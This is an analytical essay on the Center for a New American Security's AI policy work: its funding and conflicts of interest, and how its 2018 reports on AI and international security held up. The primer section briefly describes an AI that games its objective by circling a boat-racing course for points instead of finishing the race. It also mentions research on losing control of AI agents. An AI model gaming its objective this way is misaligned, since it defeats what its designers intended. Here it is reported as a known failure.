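The Quincy Institute (2025), a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, ranked CNAS second among the think tanks it tracked in money received from Pentagon contractors, with $6.6 million between 2019 and 2023. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile from a conservative research group, lists revenue of $55.6 million for 2020 to 2023 alone. On these figures, contractors supplied less than 12 percent of the center's revenue from 2019 to 2023. CNAS reports gifts in bands, so any total is an estimate and the true share could be higher. InfluenceWatch also lists about $4 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments for the same five years.

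Technology companies may be the donors that matter more for AI policy. In the year to September 2024, CNAS received at least $500,000 each from Amazon and Microsoft and at least $250,000 from Google. Nvidia and Meta gave smaller amounts, as did Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military. Schmidt, the main speaker at the 2017 summit, personally gave between $250,000 and $499,999. Many of these donors would gain or lose from the rules on chips, models and military purchasing that CNAS's researchers recommend.

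CNAS replies with its policy on intellectual independence, under which it keeps sole control of what it publishes. It also says that it does not lobby or advocate for any outside interest, and that it names all its donors on its website every year. These are real protections, because donors have no right to rewrite a report and readers can look up who they are.

They don't fully answer the critics, though. Editorial control doesn't affect which subjects attract money, and a researcher may avoid offending a donor without being asked to. Readers of a particular report also can't tell from an annual list who paid for it, as with the web versions of the Initiative's 2018 reports.

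SparkCognition is the clearest example within the Initiative. The company sold AI to industry and the Air Force. It sponsored the summit, where its founder, Amir Husain, spoke on a panel and led a session. He then joined the Task Force as a member and a partner. At the Task Force's press briefing, he described his company's business and customers, and Scharre spoke of making it easier for the government to buy AI. CNAS disclosed these ties, and there is no evidence that Husain changed a recommendation, but he had an obvious commercial interest in one of the questions the Task Force was considering.

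CNAS has received government money, but in February 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit ties with several think tanks, including CNAS, and bar service members from certain fellowships at institutions on its list.

### The current program

CNAS's main AI work is now called AI Security and Stability. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* credits Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, for funding. The latest grant, of about $8.3 million over three years, is for AI policy and governance, according to Good Ventures. InfluenceWatch lists this sum twice for 2025, once under Coefficient Giving and once under the Good Ventures Foundation, but these are almost certainly two records of one grant.

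Philanthropic money raises some of the same questions as corporate money. Coefficient Giving sells no weapons or chips, but it has firm views about the risks of advanced AI and funds research on them. The difference is that this funder is listed on the program's page.

The program is broader than the Initiative was in 2017. Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, works on it with staff from four of the center's research programs. They study Chinese decision-making about AI, the use of export controls and other economic tools, and ways to govern AI through the computing hardware it needs. They also study dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyber operations and biological weapons, and the loss of control of AI agents.

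Other funders support related work at CNAS. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to help the US government detect dangerous AI and contain it after an incident. The researchers plan to study protections for whistleblowers, a possible safety review board, and ways for companies and agencies to manage a crisis together. Much of this resembles what Danzig recommended in 2018.

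## The Initiative's 2018 Reports on AI and International Security

In the summer of 2018 the Initiative published a three-part series on how AI might affect relations between countries. Scharre and Horowitz wrote the first part, a primer published on June 19. Horowitz, Scharre, Allen, Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle wrote the second, published on July 10. Horowitz, Kania, Allen and Scharre wrote the third, on competition between states, published on July 25. All three deal mainly with narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

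CNAS's primer, *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018), explains how machines learn from data and spends much of its length on how they fail. A "brittle" system works well until conditions change. Other systems achieve their stated goal in a way their designers didn't intend, like the program in a boat-racing game that circled through the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Enemies can exploit such weaknesses. Researchers had already 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier mistook for a rifle. Scharre and Horowitz expected governments to use AI anyway, just as governments kept using computers after learning that they could be hacked. Their description of AI systems as confined to one domain is now out of date, since a single model can write software, translate and answer medical questions.

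### Direct uses of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Horowitz, Scharre, Allen and colleagues, 2018) first covers what governments and their enemies could do with AI, then how AI might change economies and societies and thereby change the risk of conflict.

Most of the report's cybersecurity examples are techniques that help both attackers and defenders. Fuzzing, for example, is a way to find flaws in software by feeding a program randomly altered inputs and seeing what breaks. Researchers at Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had trained neural networks to predict which alterations were most likely to expose a flaw. Knowing about a flaw can help a defender repair the program or an attacker break in. In the report's forecast, AI would also write phishing messages tailored to each victim, giving small groups abilities that once required a large organization.

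The report described a similar contest over disinformation. AI could tailor propaganda to particular readers and run automated accounts to spread it, while other AI systems looked for false stories and fake accounts. But according to the report, detection often lagged behind, and people would have to stay involved because filtering requires judgments about what is true.

The pages on illicit finance are the most concrete. US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, so criminals learn to stay below that limit. A system trained on many accounts could spot a pattern of smaller payments and connect the people behind them. It might also reduce false alarms, which are a serious problem. One study found that 80 to 90 percent of suspicious activity reports had no value. Privacy laws often stop banks from sharing data across borders, but a bank could train a system in one country and move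 only the trained model to the next. This would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it, because the model can leak some of its training data.

For defense, the authors suggested that two AI systems could both improve by practicing against each other, one sending radio signals and the other jamming them. They also expected large savings in dull work such as accounting and predicting when equipment needs repair. Intelligence agencies could use AI to sort through more data than analysts can read. But facial recognition would make it harder for spies to travel under false names, although forged records would help agencies invent pasts for them.

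The report offered these as illustrations and did not rank them by cost or likelihood, so an official with a limited budget would learn from it what might be possible but not what to buy first.

### Forged recordings and the "end of truth"

Of the indirect effects, the report described the threat to evidence most vividly. President Nixon kept enough Senate support to survive two years of investigative reporting on Watergate, and lost it only after the release of tapes that recorded him condoning a cover-up. The tapes settled the matter because nobody could have forged them convincingly. If forgery became easy, a guilty president could claim that such tapes were fake.

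According to the July 2018 report, forged audio and video still sounded and looked wrong, but would probably fool untrained people in less than five years. Three weeks earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had written in the primer that such forgeries were already indistinguishable from the real thing. The later claim was more careful, and readers could check it in July 2023.

The forecast was broadly right. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time. They recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 percent of the time, not far above guessing. The 2018 report quotes Farid, a forensics expert, on the "arms race" between forgers and detectors.

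In a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with forged versions of colleagues. This fits the 2018 prediction that forgery would extend phishing from email to phone calls and video conferences. The exact timing is harder to confirm, because a test published in 2025 can't show what would have fooled people two years earlier.

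### Automation and young workers

The authors argued that automation could lead to war in several steps. It displaces workers or holds down their wages, the resulting resentment feeds nationalist movements, and people who blame foreigners for their troubles become more willing to support conflict. Each step is plausible, but the authors did not estimate how likely any of them was. Even the first was very uncertain. One study they cited put 47 percent of US workers at risk by about 2030, while the consulting firm McKinsey thought that only about 5 percent of existing jobs could be fully automated.

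They also made their own estimate of each age group's exposure to automation. They combined McKinsey's estimates of the share of tasks that machines could do in each sector of the economy with Bureau of Labor Statistics data on the ages of workers in each sector. As a hypothetical example, if half of an age group worked in restaurants, where machines could do 70 percent of the tasks, and half in schools, where they could do 30 percent, the group's exposure would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 percent.

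The report found that the youngest workers were the most exposed to automation, especially those aged 16 to 19 and 20 to 24. It described some reassurance in the fact that young people have the most time to retrain, but warned that many students pay for college with the entry-level jobs that machines might take.

The method's serious weakness is that it gives everyone in a sector the same score, so a teenage cashier counts as no more exposed than the 50-year-old who manages the store. The score therefore reflects where young people work but little of what they do there. It also measures what machines could do rather than what employers will pay for.

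Evidence from 2025 supports the forecast about age but not the reasoning behind it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used US payroll records to show that, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. But these occupations include software development, which usually requires a degree. The 2018 forecast was that the pressure would fall on less educated young people in routine jobs, and the July 25 report recommended training more coders.

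Other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom at technology companies, may explain part of the decline. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole US labor market in October 2025 and found no discernible disruption from AI. Both findings can be true, because young workers in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce.

### AI compared with electricity

CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) starts from the idea that AI is more like electricity than a weapon. Electricity changed nearly every military technology, sometimes dramatically, as with radar, and sometimes only slightly, as when electrical detonators replaced burning fuses. Countries became powerful by finding good uses for electricity, not just by having it.

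Horowitz (2018) had developed this argument two months earlier in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, where he applied his "adoption capacity theory". The theory explains how quickly a military innovation spreads by how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. His favorite example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's leader in battleships, treated it as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships. Japan and the United States, which had invested less in battleships, used the carrier as a floating airfield and transformed war at sea.

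Horowitz described two possible futures. If military AI closely resembles commercial AI, as it does in image recognition, companies everywhere will develop it and the first country to use it will soon lose its lead. If the most valuable uses are specific to war, such as software that manages a battle, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing, the leading countries could stay ahead for longer. Stealth aircraft gave the United States a generation's advantage partly because stealth has no civilian market.

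The July 25 authors proposed six elements of national power in an age of AI:

- the right data for the task, since a mass of cell phone records won't help a system read satellite images
- skilled people, at a time when new PhDs could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year
- computing resources
- organizations prepared to change how they work
- cooperation between government and private companies, where they thought China had a significant edge
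- willingness to act, because privacy rules and other limits may slow adoption

They acknowledged that it was too early to know which would matter most. The last element is awkward because it treats legal protections partly as a handicap. They did recognize that these protections benefit citizens, and they left open how the tradeoff would affect national power.

### Hardware or software?

Software is usually easy to copy and hardware is not, and the paper describes AI as both. Training an advanced system requires specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, but the finished system is a file that others can download. The country with the most computing power should therefore be better at creating new systems, while poorer countries can use systems that someone else has trained.

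The best supported of the series' main forecasts is that computing power would give an advantage in AI. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote that its model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it had used less computation in training. A developer has some reason to blame limited computing power for its model's weaknesses, but DeepSeek's explanation fits the wider pattern. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes at least a decade in which more data and computing power steadily produced better AI.

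DeepSeek also let anyone download V3.2, as the Initiative would have expected in 2018. The Initiative supposed that running a trained system might take far less hardware than creating it. This was less prescient, because since 2024 developers have improved their models' answers by having them do much more computation on each question. A country that copies a model may still lack the chips to run it for millions of people.

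### China, India and Russia

The three case studies, of China, India and Russia, describe very different positions. China planned to build an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, by 2030. It had assigned particular fields to its largest technology companies, such as self-driving cars to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. India had plenty of engineers but too few AI specialists, and its AI start-ups had raised less than $100 million between 2014 and 2017. Russia invested only an estimated 700 million rubles, or $12.5 million, but its defense ministry and weapons makers were pressing ahead with military robots.

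These figures can't be used to rank the three countries, because the first is a target, the second is private fundraising and the third is an estimate of current investment. The Chinese figure also reflects the government's ambition more than what Chinese companies could do. The case studies are more useful for showing who led AI development. In China, companies led it before the state made it a priority, whereas in Russia the military led from the start.

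### The eleven recommendations

| Area | What the authors wanted the US government to do |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Adopt a national AI strategy |
| Research | Update the 2016 research plan and add one for national security |
| Funding | Pay for security uses that companies are unlikely to fund |
| Acquisitions | Remove barriers to buying and using AI quickly |
| Safety | Fund safety research and have "red teams" attack systems before deployment |
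| Metrics | Track AI capabilities and their spread around the world |
| Education | Invest in technical training and help workers adapt |
| Immigration | Attract leading AI researchers and encourage them to stay |
| Data | Regulate data with both privacy and national advantage in mind |
| Competition | Protect intellectual property, limit sensitive exports and reform the review of foreign investment |
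| Norms | Lead work on international principles for safe use |

The U.S. government later did much of this, but the timing makes it hard to credit the report. On August 13, 2018, 19 days after the report appeared, President Trump signed a defense act that strengthened the review of foreign investment and created a National Security Commission on AI. Congress had been working on both before July, and the report mentioned a bill to create such a commission.

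The White House launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019. An article in Foreign Policy (2019), which CNAS excerpted on its website, described this as an important step but still called for a national strategy. In *Policy Roundtable*, Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl reported that the 2020 budget proposed $850 million for the American AI Initiative. They also described a DARPA program to make AI harder to deceive, which is close to the safety recommendation. On norms, the Pentagon issued ethical principles for AI in 2020.

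Progress on testing was slower. In 2019, an assessment that Congress had requested from the research organization RAND found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI was safe where safety was critical. A 2021 Pentagon memo called for a better testing framework. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

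The government was more persistent about competition with China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips, which put the paper's point about computing power into practice. It has recently moved the other way on immigration. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

### Does talk of a race help cause one?

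The July 25 report warned that sharper competition could produce a "race to the bottom in AI safety", the danger that the Stability Project later took up. Yet it also described the stakes in "the race for AI leadership" as high and raised the concern that America's "Sputnik moment" might come too late. The report mistakenly described Sputnik, a satellite launched in 1957, as the launch of a person into space in 1958.

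Critics had already objected to this kind of language. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the dangers of both the race narrative and a real race, including weaker safety and a greater risk of conflict. The concern resembles Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each side races only because it expects the other to.

Some of the best evidence for a spiral comes from the July 25 report. According to its chapter on China, the Obama administration's 2016 papers on AI, together with the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a Go champion, convinced Chinese leaders that they could fall behind. China published its national plan the next year. The report then contrasted that plan with the United States' lack of a strategy. Each government's efforts gave the other a reason to do more, but this doesn't show that either country deployed an unsafe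 system as a result.

Three months before she co-wrote the report, Kania criticized the arms-race label in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She argued that AI is not a weapon and that Chinese and American researchers gain from working together. She proposed that rivals cooperate on safety, as the United States did when it openly shared its technology for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But she accepted that military competition was real, so co-writing the report was consistent with her earlier position. In *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (2020), Gady interviewed her about the "fallacy" of an AI arms race.

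Horowitz was less consistent. He opened *The Algorithms of August*, published in September 2018, by saying that an AI arms race "is coming". He added that AI is "software—not hardware", a description the July report had called far too simple. In their later roundtable essay, he, Kahn and Ruhl thought arms-race language might be inappropriate, but warned that belief in an arms race could still lead countries to neglect safety.

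Scharre made the fullest case against the "arms race" label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used a standard definition under which rivals' military spending must grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a usual 4 to 5 percent. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that in a year would have raised total spending by only 0.7 percent. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI was still only about 1 percent of the US defense budget, and that the real contest was over which military could adopt it well.

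Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous, as he had in his 2019 article *Killer Apps*. In 2021 he advised governments to invest in testing, tell rivals that they were doing so, and avoid claims of an "AI arms race". Open Philanthropy and Carnegie Corporation helped fund the 2021 article, so in this case Open Philanthropy's money has a documented link to his published views on AI.

The argument has since moved from military spending to the development of AI more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues judged in 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher view, that the story of an AI race began as a fiction and that many of its Western promoters profit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies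 in both China and the United States use the story to resist regulation.

Scharre's advice seems sound, since a government gives up very little by dropping the word "race". But his best example suggests that better language would solve only part of the problem. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the US military ran 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline, not fear of a foreign rival.
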